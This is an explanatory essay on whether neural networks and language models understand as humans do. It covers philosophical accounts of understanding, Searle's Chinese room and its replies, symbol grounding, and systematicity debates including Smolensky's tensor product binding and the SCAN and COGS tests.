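# Whether neural networks understand as humans do, and how what they learn can be edited compared with conventional programs

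## What are a conventional program, a neural network and understanding?

A conventional program is software whose behaviour follows from instructions, rules or stored records that people wrote and can read. A neural network is also software, but its programmers write only a general procedure for calculating with a very large set of numbers. A training process then uses examples to adjust those numbers until the results are good. Large language models, the networks behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, are made this way. They answer questions, translate and write code, although nobody wrote the rules they use to do so.

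That difference raises two questions. The first is whether a neural network understands anything and, if so, whether it understands in the way people do. Philosophers, psychologists and computer scientists disagree about this. The second is how engineers can correct a network that gives wrong answers, since they cannot find a faulty line of code and change it. The two questions are related because understanding a subject seems to involve connecting facts about it. A person who understands a subject and learns that one fact has changed will usually revise several other beliefs about it.

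### One fact, stored and learned

Take the fact that the capital of Australia is Canberra. In a database it is one row of a table:

| Country | Capital |
|---|---|
| Australia | Canberra |
| Austria | Vienna |

A program that prints Australia's capital finds the country's row in the database and reads the second column. The database administrator can see that row and overwrite it with one command.

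A language model produces the same answer differently. Given the text "The capital of Australia is", it computes a high probability that the next word is "Canberra". Its code describes arithmetic on tables of numbers and doesn't include the fact that Canberra is the capital. The same code would work for a model trained only on records of chess games. Models that share this code differ in their weights, the numbers that training adjusts and that hold what the network has learned.

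A neural network consists of layers of units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by weights, adds the products, applies a fixed function to the sum and passes the result to the next layer. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, describe how training sets the weights. A loss function measures how badly the network did on an example, an optimisation algorithm shifts the weights a little to reduce the loss, and the cycle repeats over millions or billions of examples.

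For a language model, the task during most of this is next-token prediction. A token is a word or a piece of one; Keller and Eisenmann (2026), in *Understanding Large Language Models*, give the example of "unhappiness", which a common method splits into "un", "h" and "appiness". At each point in a text the model computes

P(tokenᵢ | token₁, token₂, …, tokenᵢ₋₁),

that is, a probability for every token in its vocabulary, given the tokens so far. Nobody has to label the examples, since the text itself contains the token that really came next. If many pages mention Canberra as Australia's capital, then weights that make "Canberra" probable in such places lower the loss, and training moves towards them. To write a text, the model picks a probable token, appends it and starts again with the longer sequence.

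This first stage, pretraining, often uses trillions of words. It produces a model that continues text plausibly but does not reliably follow instructions. Developers then fine-tune the model, which means training it further on new examples. They first use sample requests with good responses, then people's judgements of which outputs are better. For so-called reasoning models, they also train the network to write out intermediate steps before it answers.

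### Inside a transformer

Almost all current language models are transformers, a design from 2017. A transformer turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of blocks. Each block contains an attention layer and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP) layer, and each layer adds its output to the vector. The numbers the network computes along the way are its activations. They change with the input, whereas the weights stay fixed after training.

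At the input to the first layer, the vector for "bat" is the same in every text and mixes the animal with the piece of sports equipment. Attention adds information from the context. For every token, an attention head computes a query vector q, a key vector k and a value vector v. It compares the current token's query with the keys of the earlier tokens, converts the scores into shares aᵢ that add up to one, and adds the weighted sum Σ aᵢvᵢ to the current token's vector. If "baseball" occurs earlier in the passage, the vector for "bat" moves towards the sporting sense.

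The MLP layer processes each token's vector separately, and researchers think that much of a transformer's factual recall happens there. Its calculation has the form

x → W₂ · σ(W₁ · x).

The matrix W₁ expands the vector x, the function σ suppresses weak values, and W₂ returns the result to the original size. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, use an idealised example to show how these steps can store a fact. In the example, one unit in the expanded layer becomes active only when the text concerns the Golden Gate Bridge, and one unit in the output represents being in San Francisco. A single large weight between the two units encodes where the bridge is.

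Real networks are seldom so tidy, because a recognisable thing or property usually corresponds to a direction in the activations (a feature) that runs across many units. The matrix W₂ transforms the direction for the bridge into a mixture, perhaps 0.9 of "San Francisco", 1.0 of "completed in 1937" and 0.8 of "designed by Joseph Strauss". The network would produce "Canberra" in a similar way. The MLP layers add what goes with Australia to the vector for "Australia", attention carries the relevant part to the end of the sentence, and a last step converts the final vector into probabilities for the next token. The fact therefore has a physical basis in the weights, but the same weights also carry many other facts, and attention layers hold some associations too.

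### What the training objective leaves open

Millière and Buckner use the term "redescription fallacy" for the argument that a neural network can't understand because it learned to predict the next token and therefore only predicts tokens. They find two mistakes in this argument. The first is to overlook fine-tuning, which optimises the network for other things. The second is to treat the objective that shaped a system as a full description of what the system does. The second is more serious because it would still be a mistake for a model that had only been through pretraining.

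A training objective determines which answers score well, but not how a network arrives at them. A network could lower its loss by counting how often certain words follow one another, as the older n-gram models did, by storing whole passages, or by developing an internal procedure that works out the answer. Beckmann and Queloz cite evidence for each of these in language models. Keller and Eisenmann make the related point that engineers know the hardware, code and objective exactly, but still cannot predict from the objective, data and design which abilities will appear.

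This removes a bad argument that neural networks don't understand, but it gives no reason to think they do. The starting conditions still matter, because the training data and the objective limit what a network can learn, and complexity theory gives provable bounds on what a transformer can compute. Within those limits, one has to examine the trained network to find out what it has learned.

The first step in examining whether a network understands is to test it. Cognitive scientists distinguish performance, which is what a system does on a given task, from competence, which is the underlying ability. Performance is only fallible evidence of competence. A network may score well because the test questions were in its training text, or because a superficial pattern correlates with the right answers. It may also fail for reasons that have little to do with the ability being tested. If a model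 completes "The capital of Australia is" correctly but names Sydney when the question is worded differently, an examiner would be unsure how much the first answer shows about what the model knows.

### Senses of "understand"

In the weakest sense of the word, understanding something means giving the right answers about it. Someone who asks whether a phone understands Welsh normally means the word in this sense.

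Most philosophers who write about understanding think it requires more than true beliefs. Grimm (2009), in *Understanding*, notes that scientists seek something beyond a collection of true beliefs, and Grimm (2011), in *The Value of Understanding*, describes it as being able to "grasp" or "see" how parts of the world are systematically related. Jonathan Kvanvig similarly describes understanding as grasping the explanatory and conceptual links between pieces of information. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, understanding why the coffee spilled means connecting the spill with the knee that jostled the table. By this standard, a child who has memorised a list of capitals knows that Canberra is one but understands very little about it compared with an adult who can say that parliament sits there and what would have to move if the government chose another city.

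The third sense of understanding is the conscious experience of meaning. A mother who tells her 13-year-old daughter that she does not know what love is means that the girl has not experienced it, even if she knows the word. Chen, Grimm and colleagues take this example from the philosopher Stephen Turner in *Machine understanding*. They also report ongoing disagreement over whether understanding in general requires consciousness. Some philosophers think it requires the ability to imagine. For example, someone who knows that the Sun is 1,300,000 times the size of the Earth may still understand the difference better after seeing a bowling ball beside a peppercorn. Researchers have no agreed way to measure conscious experience, so if understanding requires it, tests cannot currently settle whether a machine understands.

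### What counts, and how much

Chen and colleagues propose a way to separate such disagreements. They treat every claim about understanding as having the form "S understands T", and the first step is to specify S and T. S might be language models as a class, one particular trained model, or a model together with the web and the person who prompts it. T might be English grammar or falling bodies.

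Two imaginary systems for predicting how far an object falls show why the rest of the scheme matters. LOOK-UP contains a table of measurements and gets 83% of a test right. EQUATION computes d = ½gt², ignores air resistance and gets 76%. If understanding consists in performing well, LOOK-UP understands better. If performance is only evidence of something internal, EQUATION has the better claim to understanding, because it represents how distance depends on time. The paper calls the first kind of account ability-based and the second model-based. An ability-based account can still favour EQUATION if the test includes times missing from the table.

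Both types of account have weaknesses, because a system might contain the right internal structure and never use it, and a finite set of correct answers never establishes how far the ability extends. Either account can also add requirements, such as conscious experience or the right causal history. For example, an image classifier may sort pictures into "class 949". On the causal history view, that class is about strawberries because the training pictures showed strawberries.

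Chen and colleagues leave the choice among these accounts to others. Freeborn (2026), in *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems*, makes one, and deliberately builds it so that nothing in it presupposes a human mind. A system understands a property of some target to the extent that it meets four conditions:

- it contains an adequate model of some aspect of the target;
- the model tracks the property without merely memorising it;
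- stable "bridge principles", such as the rules that turn a situation into input and output into a claim, connect model and target;
- the system can use the model to derive the property, at least approximately.

The second condition gives the account its scale. Let L(D) be the length of a plain listing of the data, L(H) the length of a hypothesis about them, and L(D | H) what remains to be specified once the hypothesis is in place. There is real compression only if

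L(H) + L(D | H) < L(D).

Pure memorisation involves no compression, so it counts as zero understanding. Compression alone is not enough, because a network can also compress by relying on an accidental cue, such as the background of a photograph. Freeborn therefore adds a test of robustness: predictions should stay stable when irrelevant features change. Astronomy illustrates how understanding comes in degrees. Tycho Brahe could interpolate between his observations of Mars, Johannes Kepler understood more because he could derive the positions from an ellipse, and Newton understood more still because he could derive the ellipse from a law of force.

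The account is thin, as its author says, and many kinds of system could meet its conditions. None of the four mentions training, so a hand-written program that computes orbits from Newton's laws would seem to satisfy them. The account also fits some targets better than others. A list of capitals can hardly be compressed, because nobody can calculate "Canberra" from other facts about Australia, and people memorise it too. Understanding a fact like this has to lie in what it connects with. Freeborn develops the account for neural networks in general and holds that language models need separate treatment. One would have to ask first whether they understand language, and then whether that gives them an understanding of the world it describes.

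Beckmann and Queloz do write about language models, and they distinguish kinds of understanding by what a network connects. They start from the same idea as Grimm and Kvanvig, and arrange the kinds in three tiers:

- Conceptual understanding links different appearances of one thing. "Australia", its name in Japanese and "the country whose capital is Canberra" all activate a common internal representation.
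- State-of-the-world understanding links such representations into contingent facts, for instance that Canberra is the capital. It includes keeping track of a situation that changes, such as the position in a board game.
- Principled understanding replaces a stock of separate facts with a rule that generates them, as when a network stops relying on memorised sums and computes them by a general method.

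Researchers can look for each tier inside a network, but using the tiers means choosing a definition of understanding in advance. A reader who thinks that meaning requires experience, or contact with the things that words stand for, can accept every finding and still decline to use the word "understanding". The middle tier is also easy to meet if a bare link between two representations is enough, because the database row links "Australia" and "Canberra" too. The row does not meet the first tier, and it connects to no further facts except those a programmer has supplied.

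### What "as humans do" adds

A network could understand something in a way that no person does. The claim that it understands as humans do therefore needs separate evidence about whether it succeeds and fails where people do, and whether it does so by similar means. Beckmann and Queloz argue that language models do understand, but largely not as humans do. They describe the models as running a "motley mix" of good and crude mechanisms side by side. People also use shortcuts, but they can override them and look for a few principles that cover many cases.

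That contrast may overrate people, because it measures networks against mature scientific understanding, and many adults know their capitals only as a bare list. Cameron Buckner calls judging machines against an idealised human "anthropofabulation", and Chen and colleagues repeat his warning against it. They also warn against the opposite mistake of crediting machines with too much because they do well on human tests. A high mark in the bar exam is decent evidence that a law graduate understands law, because people with such marks tend to have relevant experience and be able to handle new cases. By their account, GPT-4 scored in the top 10% without any legal experience, and perhaps without the ability to generalise that the exam is meant to detect.

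## Can processing symbols or text amount to understanding?

The American philosopher John Searle made the best-known argument that a machine could pass every test of understanding without understanding anything. If he is right, passing such tests does not prove that a machine understands. In *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980), he directed the argument at programs that Roger Schank's group at Yale University had written to answer questions about stories.

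Schank's programs were symbolic systems, which reason by applying explicit rules to discrete symbols. They contained a "script" of what usually happens in a restaurant. Suppose a man's hamburger arrives burned and he storms out without paying. Given this story, such a program could answer that he did not eat the hamburger, although this is not in the story. Some researchers claimed that the program literally understood the story. Searle used the name "strong AI" for the general view that anything running the right program, with the right inputs and outputs, thereby understands.

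### The Chinese room

Searle, who knew no Chinese, imagined himself locked in a room with a set of rules in English. People outside pass in Chinese symbols, which he can identify only by their shapes, and the rules tell him which symbols to pass back. Unknown to him, the symbols he receives are a story and questions about it, and the symbols he returns are answers. The rules are so good that his answers are as convincing as a native speaker's, yet he doesn't understand a word of them. A computer running these rules as a program does only what he does, so Searle concludes that it doesn't understand the story either.

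The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* condenses this into three steps:

1. If strong AI is true, there is a program for Chinese such that any system that runs it thereby comes to understand Chinese.
2. Searle could run that program without coming to understand Chinese.
3. Therefore strong AI is false.

Searle (1990), in *Is the Brain's Mind a Computer Program?*, gave a more general version, with premises that he called axioms:

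- Computer programs are formal, or "syntactic". Their rules handle symbols without regard to what the symbols mean.
- Human minds have mental contents, or "semantics". Thoughts are about things.
- Syntax by itself neither constitutes semantics nor suffices for it.

It follows that programs don't constitute minds, and that running one is not enough by itself to give a machine a mind. This doesn't mean that machines can't think. Searle regards the brain as a machine that thinks, and he leaves open whether people could build a thinking machine from other materials.

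### The system, the robot and the simulated brain

According to the most common objection, the "systems reply", the man in the room doesn't understand Chinese but the whole system does. That system includes the man, the rules, the stores of symbols and the scratch paper. Searle answers that if the man memorised all of it and worked outdoors, the whole system would be inside him, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese.

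This answer assumes that if something inside a person understands, the person does too. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Jack Copeland doubts that. Parts of our brains solve the equations needed to catch a cricket ball, although most of us couldn't solve them ourselves. David Cole adds that if someone asked the room in Chinese how tall it was or what it had eaten for breakfast, the answers would not describe Searle. If anyone understands the questions, it is a distinct "virtual" mind that the program creates, and Searle's own ignorance of Chinese has no bearing on whether that mind understands.

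Copeland and Cole show that the man's ignorance doesn't prove that nothing understands, but they don't show that something does. Searle objects that the only reason to believe in a second mind is that the answers are good, and he disputes that good answers are enough to show understanding.

The "robot reply" is that a computer with a body could connect the word "hamburger" with the thing, because it would have a camera to see hamburgers and arms to pick them up. Searle responds that people who give this reply have conceded that manipulating symbols is not sufficient for understanding. He then imagines himself inside the robot, following rules for manipulating symbols. Some of the symbols he receives come from the camera, and some that he sends out move the robot's legs, but he knows neither fact. He concludes that the robot understands nothing. Here too he infers what the whole robot knows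 from what the man inside knows, so anyone who rejected that inference in the first case will reject it here.

According to the "brain simulator reply", a program could copy the firing of every neuron in a Chinese speaker's brain, and it would be odd to say that the speaker understands and the copy doesn't. Searle responds by imagining a man who opens and closes valves in a huge network of water pipes, with one connection for each synapse. The pipes reproduce the pattern of the firings, but he thinks it absurd to say that the man and the pipes together understand Chinese. In his view, the simulation leaves out the brain's causal powers. He later compared such a simulation to a computer model of digestion, which can't digest a pizza.

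The comparison works only if understanding resembles digestion. A simulation of someone adding two numbers does add them, and understanding might be more like addition. Churchland and Churchland (1990) make a related argument in *Could a Machine Think?* that an artificial mind would need only the relevant causal powers of a brain, and not, for example, the power to smell bad when it rots. Only research can establish which powers are relevant.

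Churchland and Churchland also object to the third axiom, which they think assumes almost everything that Searle wants to prove. They imagine a critic of James Clerk Maxwell, who suggested in 1864 that light is an electromagnetic wave. The critic waves a magnet about in a dark room, sees no light, and concludes that electromagnetic forces can't constitute light. The critic is wrong because the magnet does produce electromagnetic waves, which oscillate far too slowly for the eye to detect. Churchland and Churchland agree with Searle that his room doesn't understand Chinese, but they deny that imagining it shows what symbol processing in general could achieve.

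Searle replies that electromagnetic waves have physical effects that explain light, whereas symbols, considered purely as symbols, have none. Symbols also have no fixed meaning. A bored man in the room could decide that his symbols stand for chess moves, and someone looking through the window could read them as stock-market predictions. This is his best argument for the axiom. Answering it requires explaining what ties a symbol to one thing and not another, and the theories of meaning discussed below are attempts to explain this.

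### The Chinese gym

Searle's argument did not at first concern neural networks. When networks became prominent in the 1980s, under the name "connectionism", he extended it to them in two ways. First, he pointed out that an ordinary step-by-step computer can compute anything a parallel network can, and that most networks ran on such computers. Second, he replaced the room with a "Chinese gym", a hall full of English speakers who do the work of the nodes and connections in a network. Together they produce correct Chinese answers, though none of them knows any Chinese.

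Churchland and Churchland reply that no neuron in an English speaker's brain understands English either. They also calculate that a gym with one person for each connection in a human brain would need 10¹⁴ people, the populations of more than 10,000 Earths. They would expect such a crowd to think, though slowly, if it faithfully copied the brain's pathways.

They also exempt networks because the man in the room manipulates symbols by rules, whereas a network transforms one list of numbers into another and may or may not learn to handle symbols. That is a real difference in design, but the argument still applies to networks. A person with enough time and paper could carry out every multiplication in a transformer, using a rule book that listed its weights, without learning any Chinese. Searle means his argument to apply to any computational system, whether a programmer wrote its rules or training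 set its weights.

The Chinese room argument therefore applies equally to neural networks and conventional programs. If it is sound, neither Schank's story reader nor a current chatbot understands anything merely by computing. If it fails because a whole can understand what its parts do not, it doesn't rule out understanding in either system.

### Blockhead and the lookup table

The American philosopher Ned Block proposed a different imaginary machine in 1981. His "Blockhead" holds intelligent conversations by looking up what has been said so far in a database of all possible exchanges and returning the stored reply. Block meant it as a counterexample to the Turing test, which a computer passes if a judge can't tell its conversation from a person's. Blockhead would pass without being intelligent, because any intelligence in its replies would come from whoever compiled the database.

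Blockhead supports a weaker conclusion than the Chinese room. It shows that whether a system understands depends on how it produces its answers, so a program that works differently might still understand. The question for a language model is whether it works like Blockhead.

Language models do not literally look up their text in a stored table. Millière and Buckner cite evidence that the models memorise some passages word for word but also write text that appears nowhere in their training data, and that their capacity to memorise is limited. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁹⁴ different strings of 20 tokens. Even if only one in 10³⁰ made sense, a complete table would need 10⁶⁴ entries, far more than any computer could store.

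A sceptic can fall back on the subtler claim that a model fills in answers between examples it has memorised and fails when a case is too unlike them. Such a model would be much better than a lookup table but still much worse than a person who understands the subject.

### Words without a world

The Chinese room is an argument about computation. A second argument, which the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad named the symbol grounding problem in 1990, concerns what a system has had contact with. Grounding is the connection between symbols and the things they stand for. In the version retold in *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026), someone who knows no Chinese tries to learn it from a Chinese–Chinese dictionary. Every definition leads to more Chinese words, so the learner never gets from the words to the things they stand for.

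The database of capitals is a simple example of this problem. If its administrator replaced "Canberra" with "K17" in every record, the program would work as before, and only its users would notice. Similarly, text reaches a language model as token numbers, and if developers shuffled those numbers consistently before training, they would get an equally good model. The training text gives the model an enormous number of relations among tokens, but apparently nothing that links any of them to a city.

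Emily Bender and Alexander Koller applied this reasoning to language models in 2020. In their thought experiment, two people stranded on separate islands send each other messages through an underwater cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable, learns the statistical patterns in the messages, and starts to answer in place of one of the islanders. It can manage small talk, but when the other islander asks for help fending off a bear, it cannot give useful advice because it has never had access to the world that the words describe. Bender and Koller conclude that a system trained only on the form of language cannot learn meaning, whatever its size.

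The octopus story combines a prediction about behaviour, that the octopus would give a bad answer, with a claim about meaning. The prediction is a poor guide to current models because the octopus has seen only two people's messages, while a language model's training text includes plenty of advice about bears. The claim about meaning could still be true of a model that gave an excellent answer.

Bender and Koller's argument is also narrower than Searle's, because they object to training on text alone and leave room for other kinds of training, whereas Searle argues that no program is sufficient for understanding, however people connect it to the world. Researchers disagree about whether text alone is enough. In a 2022 survey that van Duijn and colleagues report, about half of the specialists in language processing agreed that a model trained only on text could understand language in some non-trivial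 sense.

### Borrowed reference

One reply is that a speaker can refer to a thing without having had contact with it. Most people who mention the mathematician Peano never met him and know little about him. According to the theory that Saul Kripke and Hilary Putnam developed, they can still refer to him because a chain of use connects their word to an occasion on which someone gave Peano that name. Kripke argued that a speaker can refer to someone even if most of what the speaker believes about that person is false. Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen argued in 2024 that a language model's words could refer in the same way. The people who wrote its training text were part of such chains, and the model may be too if it counts as a member of their linguistic community.

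But Kripke also required that someone who learns a name intend to use it for the same thing as the person they learned it from, and a language model may have no intentions. Millière and Buckner describe two replies to this problem. Steffen Koch argues that a model's design can take the place of this intention, since developers build models to continue the patterns of past usage. Jessica Pepp drops the requirement, pointing to children and to people who refer to something involuntarily.

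Harvey Lederman and Kyle Mahowald regard language models as cultural technologies whose output takes its meaning from human writing. New names are harder to explain on this view. A model can draw a picture out of keyboard characters and invent a name for part of the picture, though nothing in the training text links the name to that part. Lederman and Mahowald concede that such cases seem to need an intention. They suggest that one may attribute intentions to a model if doing so gives the most workable explanation of its behaviour.

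If the reply succeeds without that addition, the word "Canberra" in a chatbot's answer would refer to Canberra, and the answer could be true or false. That would refute the claim that the output is meaningless, but it would show little about whether the chatbot understands, since the word "Canberra" in the database refers to the city by the same sort of chain, through the person who typed it, and so does the word on a photocopied page. Searle could accept this, since he traces any meaning in a computer's symbols to the people who program and use it. People borrow reference too, so a model would resemble a person in that respect, but someone who can refer to Peano may still understand nothing about him.

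### Meaning as a place in a web

Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill argued in 2022 that a concept's meaning comes largely from its relations to other concepts, a view philosophers call conceptual role semantics. The expressions "justice" and "perpetual motion machine" are meaningful even though nobody can point to justice and no perpetual motion machine exists. Text contains ample evidence of how people relate such concepts, and a model could learn those relations from it.

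Nonzero's *Yes, AIs ‘understand’ things* uses a similar idea to argue against Searle that a model has a map of meanings, which the man in the room and his rule book lack. Each word's vector is a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. In a toy version with one axis for how deadly an animal is and another for its speed, a tiger would be at (10, 10) and a rattlesnake at (8, 3). Older programs differ from networks less than this suggests, because Schank's scripts also represented relations among concepts. The main difference is that people wrote those relations down one by one, while a network learns far more of them.

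A standard objection is holism. If a concept's meaning depends on its whole web of relations, any change to the web could change every meaning in it. Take two models that differ only in whether they give Canberra or Sydney as Australia's capital. On a strict reading, they mean different things by "capital", and perhaps by every other word, so they don't actually disagree. The same would be true of any two people with different beliefs, so this is a problem for the theory in general, not just for its use on networks. Its defenders can say that similar roles are enough for shared meaning, but then they have to explain how similar the roles must be.

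Other objections do concern language models. Millière and Buckner doubt whether statistical correlations between words amount to the inferences that the theory requires. Drawing an inference also seems to involve recombining concepts freely, and Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn argued that networks could do this only by implementing a symbolic system. In Block's original version of the theory, a concept's role also included its connections to what a person perceives and does, which a model trained on text lacks.

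If the reply works despite all this, it establishes more than borrowed reference does, because a model that had learned the conceptual roles would have some of the grasp of connections that Grimm and others require for understanding. Its understanding would be human-like to the extent that its concepts were connected as ours are. The match might be close for "justice" or "prime number", but for "hamburger" the model would lack the connections that come from seeing, cooking and eating one.

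### Functions that training gives

Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière ask what could make an internal state of a neural network represent something in the world. Many philosophers require that the state carry information about the thing, that the system use this information, and that the state can be wrong. Suppose flies usually cause a certain neural state in a frog, but bees sometimes cause it too. If the state represents whatever causes it, then it represents "fly or bee" and is never wrong. To count the bee as an error, one has to say that the state's function is to detect flies, and the usual explanation is that evolution preserved the state because it detected flies.

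For a network, training takes the place of evolution. Next-token prediction seems to be the wrong training for this, since it rewards internal states for tracking words rather than the world. Mollo and Millière argued in 2025 that fine-tuning on human ratings can do what next-token prediction does not. When raters prefer accurate answers, fine-tuning favours internal states that help the model get facts right, and those states thereby acquire the function of representing the facts. This would also answer Searle's point about chess and the stock market, because training would not have selected the states to represent chess moves, even if an onlooker could read them that way.

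The weak point is the raters, who see only text and reward what looks accurate to them, so one could argue that the states acquire the function of pleasing raters. Also, if only such fine-tuning can give states the function of representing the world, then, oddly, a model that had only been pretrained might give the same answer about Canberra without representing the city at all.

Success would establish that a model has internal states that are about the world and can be mistaken about it, which is a precondition for understanding the world. Researchers can test part of this by checking whether a network carries certain information and uses it, as they have done with Othello-GPT, a small network trained on the moves of a board game. But the account doesn't set networks above conventional programs, because Millière and Buckner allow that a designer's intentions may also give a system's states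 their function. A database row would then represent Australia's capital because its author meant it to. The network's representations also need not resemble a person's, which developed through perception, action and talk with others rather than through ratings of text.

### Images and action

Many current models train on images as well as text. Nonzero gives the example of pointing a phone at an apple. The model can name the fruit and suggest desserts to make with it, so it links the word to the fruit's appearance, which the octopus never could. This answers Bender and Koller's objection, at least for things a camera can show, but not Searle's, because the image reaches the network as numbers, just as the camera's signals reach the man inside the robot as more symbols. On Mollo and Millière's account, images and bodies are neither necessary nor sufficient for representing the world, and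 what matters is whether training selected internal states to represent it.

Some models can also act. A model that can run commands on a computer may delete a file and then fail to open it, which gives it feedback about the words "file" and "delete". Van Duijn and colleagues think that this weakens the octopus argument, but they note how indirect the contact is. The result usually comes back as text in the model's current input, and it changes the weights only if developers use records of such episodes for further training. The model also has nothing at stake comparable to the pain that teaches a child who touches a hot stove what "hot" means. Van Duijn and colleagues know of no study that has tested whether acting changes how a model represents the things it acts on.

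## Can networks combine ideas as systematically as symbolic systems?

A model whose words refer to things in the world would still have to combine them, including in ways nobody has written before. A symbolic system can have this ability by design, because its rules apply to any symbols of the right type. Researchers have argued since the 1980s about whether a neural network can have it too, and whether a network that did would just be implementing a symbolic system.

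### Productivity, systematicity and compositionality

Productivity is the ability to form and understand an unlimited number of sentences from a limited vocabulary and grammar. Systematicity means that certain abilities come together, so that anyone who can think "Jerry loves Paul" can also think "Paul loves Jerry". The usual explanation of both is compositionality, the principle that the meaning of a complex expression depends on the meanings of its parts and how they combine.

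Fodor and Pylyshyn (1988), in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture*, illustrate systematicity by imagining someone who learns a language by memorising a huge phrase book. This person could know how to say that Granny's cat is on Uncle Arthur's mat but not that Uncle Arthur's cat is on Granny's mat, because each entry is separate. Native speakers who can say one can always say the other, because they build both sentences from the same words, and each word contributes roughly the same meaning. Idioms are the exception, since knowing "kicked" and "bucket" doesn't help anyone understand that the man who kicked the bucket is dead.

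The argument extends from language to thought. If anyone who can think that John loves the girl can also think that the girl loves John, then the two thoughts presumably have the same parts in a different arrangement. Fodor and Pylyshyn expect this to hold for animals too. An animal that can learn to choose the picture in which the square is larger than the triangle should also be able to learn to choose the one in which the triangle is larger.

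Fodor and Pylyshyn base their argument on systematicity because their opponents could deny that human thought is productive. David Rumelhart and James McClelland, the leading network researchers of the time, pointed out that people can hardly follow "The man the boy the girl hit kissed moved". Fodor and Pylyshyn attribute this difficulty to limited memory, since people do better with more time or with pencil and paper. But the argument from systematicity avoids this dispute because it doesn't require anyone to have unlimited abilities.

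### The dilemma

In a symbolic system, the representation of "John loves the girl" contains a symbol for John, and the system's rules use that symbol's position. A rule that derives A from "A and B" works for any A and B. Neural networks in the 1980s often had one node for "A and B" and another for "A". Training could link the two nodes, but their labels had no effect on the calculation, so the network could just as easily have learned to link "A and B" to something unrelated.

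Fodor and Pylyshyn conclude that defenders of networks face a dilemma. If a network's representations have no parts that its processing responds to, nothing in its design explains why thought is systematic. If they do have such parts, the network is only one way of building a symbolic system, much as transistors are one way of building a computer. They don't object to networks of the second kind, but they think the symbols would then explain the thinking, and the network would explain only how a brain carries it out.

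The dilemma is a much stronger objection to networks as a new theory of the human mind than to the claim that a network understands. A network that had learned a symbolic system from examples would have the very ability that Fodor and Pylyshyn regard as essential to thought. Symbols do not guarantee that ability either, because a programmer could write the phrase book as a conventional program that stores one record for each sentence.

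### Binding by multiplication

The cognitive scientist Paul Smolensky replied that a network could represent structure without a separate place for each symbol. *Tensor Product Variable Binding and the Representation of Symbolic Structures* (Smolensky, 1990) treats a structure as a set of roles, each with a filler. In "Jerry loves Paul", Jerry fills the role of lover and Paul that of beloved. The network represents each role and filler as a vector, and the difficulty is recording which filler goes with which role.

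Suppose that Jerry is (1, 2) and Paul is (3, 1). Adding them gives (4, 3) whoever loves whom, so addition alone loses the difference. Smolensky's method first multiplies every number in the filler by every number in its role, an operation called the tensor product and written ⊗. Let the lover role be (1, 1) and the beloved role (1, −1). The products, with one row for each number in the filler, are:

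| Binding | First row | Second row |
|---|---|---|
| Jerry ⊗ lover | 1, 1 | 2, 2 |
| Paul ⊗ beloved | 3, −3 | 1, −1 |
| Sum: "Jerry loves Paul" | 4, −2 | 3, 1 |

"Paul loves Jerry" gives the rows (4, 2) and (3, −1), so the two sentences now have different representations made from the same four vectors.

The network can also recover the parts. To find the lover in "Jerry loves Paul", it multiplies each row of the sum by the lover role, number by number, and adds up the results:

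(4 × 1 + (−2) × 1, 3 × 1 + 1 × 1) = (2, 4).

Dividing by 2, the squared length of the role vector, gives (1, 2), the vector for Jerry. The same steps with the beloved role give (6, 2) and then (3, 1), the vector for Paul.

Recovery is exact here because the two role vectors are at right angles. Smolensky proves that exact recovery is still possible, with a slightly different calculation, as long as no role vector is a weighted sum of the others. When there are too many roles to meet this condition, the fillers interfere with one another, and the representation gradually becomes less accurate instead of failing at a fixed limit. With enough bindings, the interference becomes as strong as the right answer. If the role vectors are random, the number of bindings that fit before this happens grows with the square root of the vectors' length. Binding two vectors of 1,000 numbers each produces a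 million numbers, so the method also needs a lot of space.

Smolensky expects such a network to process the whole pattern at once by weighing many soft constraints, so that symbolic rules would describe its behaviour only approximately. He doesn't accept that it merely implements a symbolic system. He thinks a pure implementation would be as brittle as the symbolic system itself.

In a 1990 reply, Fodor and the philosopher Brian McLaughlin argued that Jerry's vector can't cause anything, because only the numbers 4, −2, 3 and 1 are physically present in the network while it represents the sentence. They also argued that a theory has to explain why minds must be systematic, not just show that a network can be. The arithmetic above counts against the first objection. A calculation that extracts (1, 2) from the sum gives a different result when Jerry's vector is different, so the vector affects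 what the network does. The second objection is harder to answer, because Smolensky chose his vectors by hand and there was no evidence in 1990 that training would produce similar ones.

### Tests with small artificial languages

In 2018, Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni tested recurrent networks, an older design than the transformer. They used SCAN, a set of 20,910 commands and the actions they call for. "Walk twice", for example, means WALK WALK. When they trained on a random 80% of the commands and tested on the rest, the best network got 99.8% right. They then trained networks on "jump" by itself and on every command without "jump", including "walk twice" and "run twice". On longer commands that contained "jump", such as "jump twice", the best network got 1.2% right. Networks trained only on commands that called for up to 22 actions got at most 20.8% right on commands that called for more.

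SCAN is now mainly of historical interest. In 2022 Denny Zhou and colleagues reported that a version of GPT-3, given 14 worked examples, could solve at least 99% of it, including the long commands. But those examples showed the model how to split a command into smaller ones, so the researchers supplied part of the systematic method. SCAN had also been public for years, so the model may have seen it in training.

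Such results are hard to interpret because a sentence that seems new may resemble thousands in a large language model's uncontrolled training text. Researchers therefore train networks from scratch on artificial data and choose exactly which combinations to leave out. Najoung Kim and Tal Linzen did this in 2020 with COGS, a test in which a network translates English sentences into logical formulas. Their networks translated 96–99% of familiar kinds of sentence correctly, but only 16–35% of sentences with new combinations.

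Later work, described by Millière and Buckner, showed that this average combines two very different results. Standard transformers are almost perfect at putting a known word into a familiar structure, such as using a noun as an object when it appeared only as a subject in training, but they fail almost completely when the structure is new. A transformer trained on phrases such as "the cat on the mat" only as objects can't handle them as subjects, and one trained only on shallow nesting can't handle deeper nesting.

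Some of this failure came from the test. The COGS formulas number each item by its word's position in the sentence. If phrases such as "on the mat" occur only after the verb in training, the network can learn to associate them with late positions and high numbers. Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues changed the training data to break such associations while keeping the meaning, and standard transformers then did significantly better on new structures. The original scores therefore reflected both the ability to build a new structure and the ability to handle an arbitrary notation. However, the improvement does not show that the transformers mastered new structures, and a symbolic parser with the right grammar would not have been misled by the original training data.

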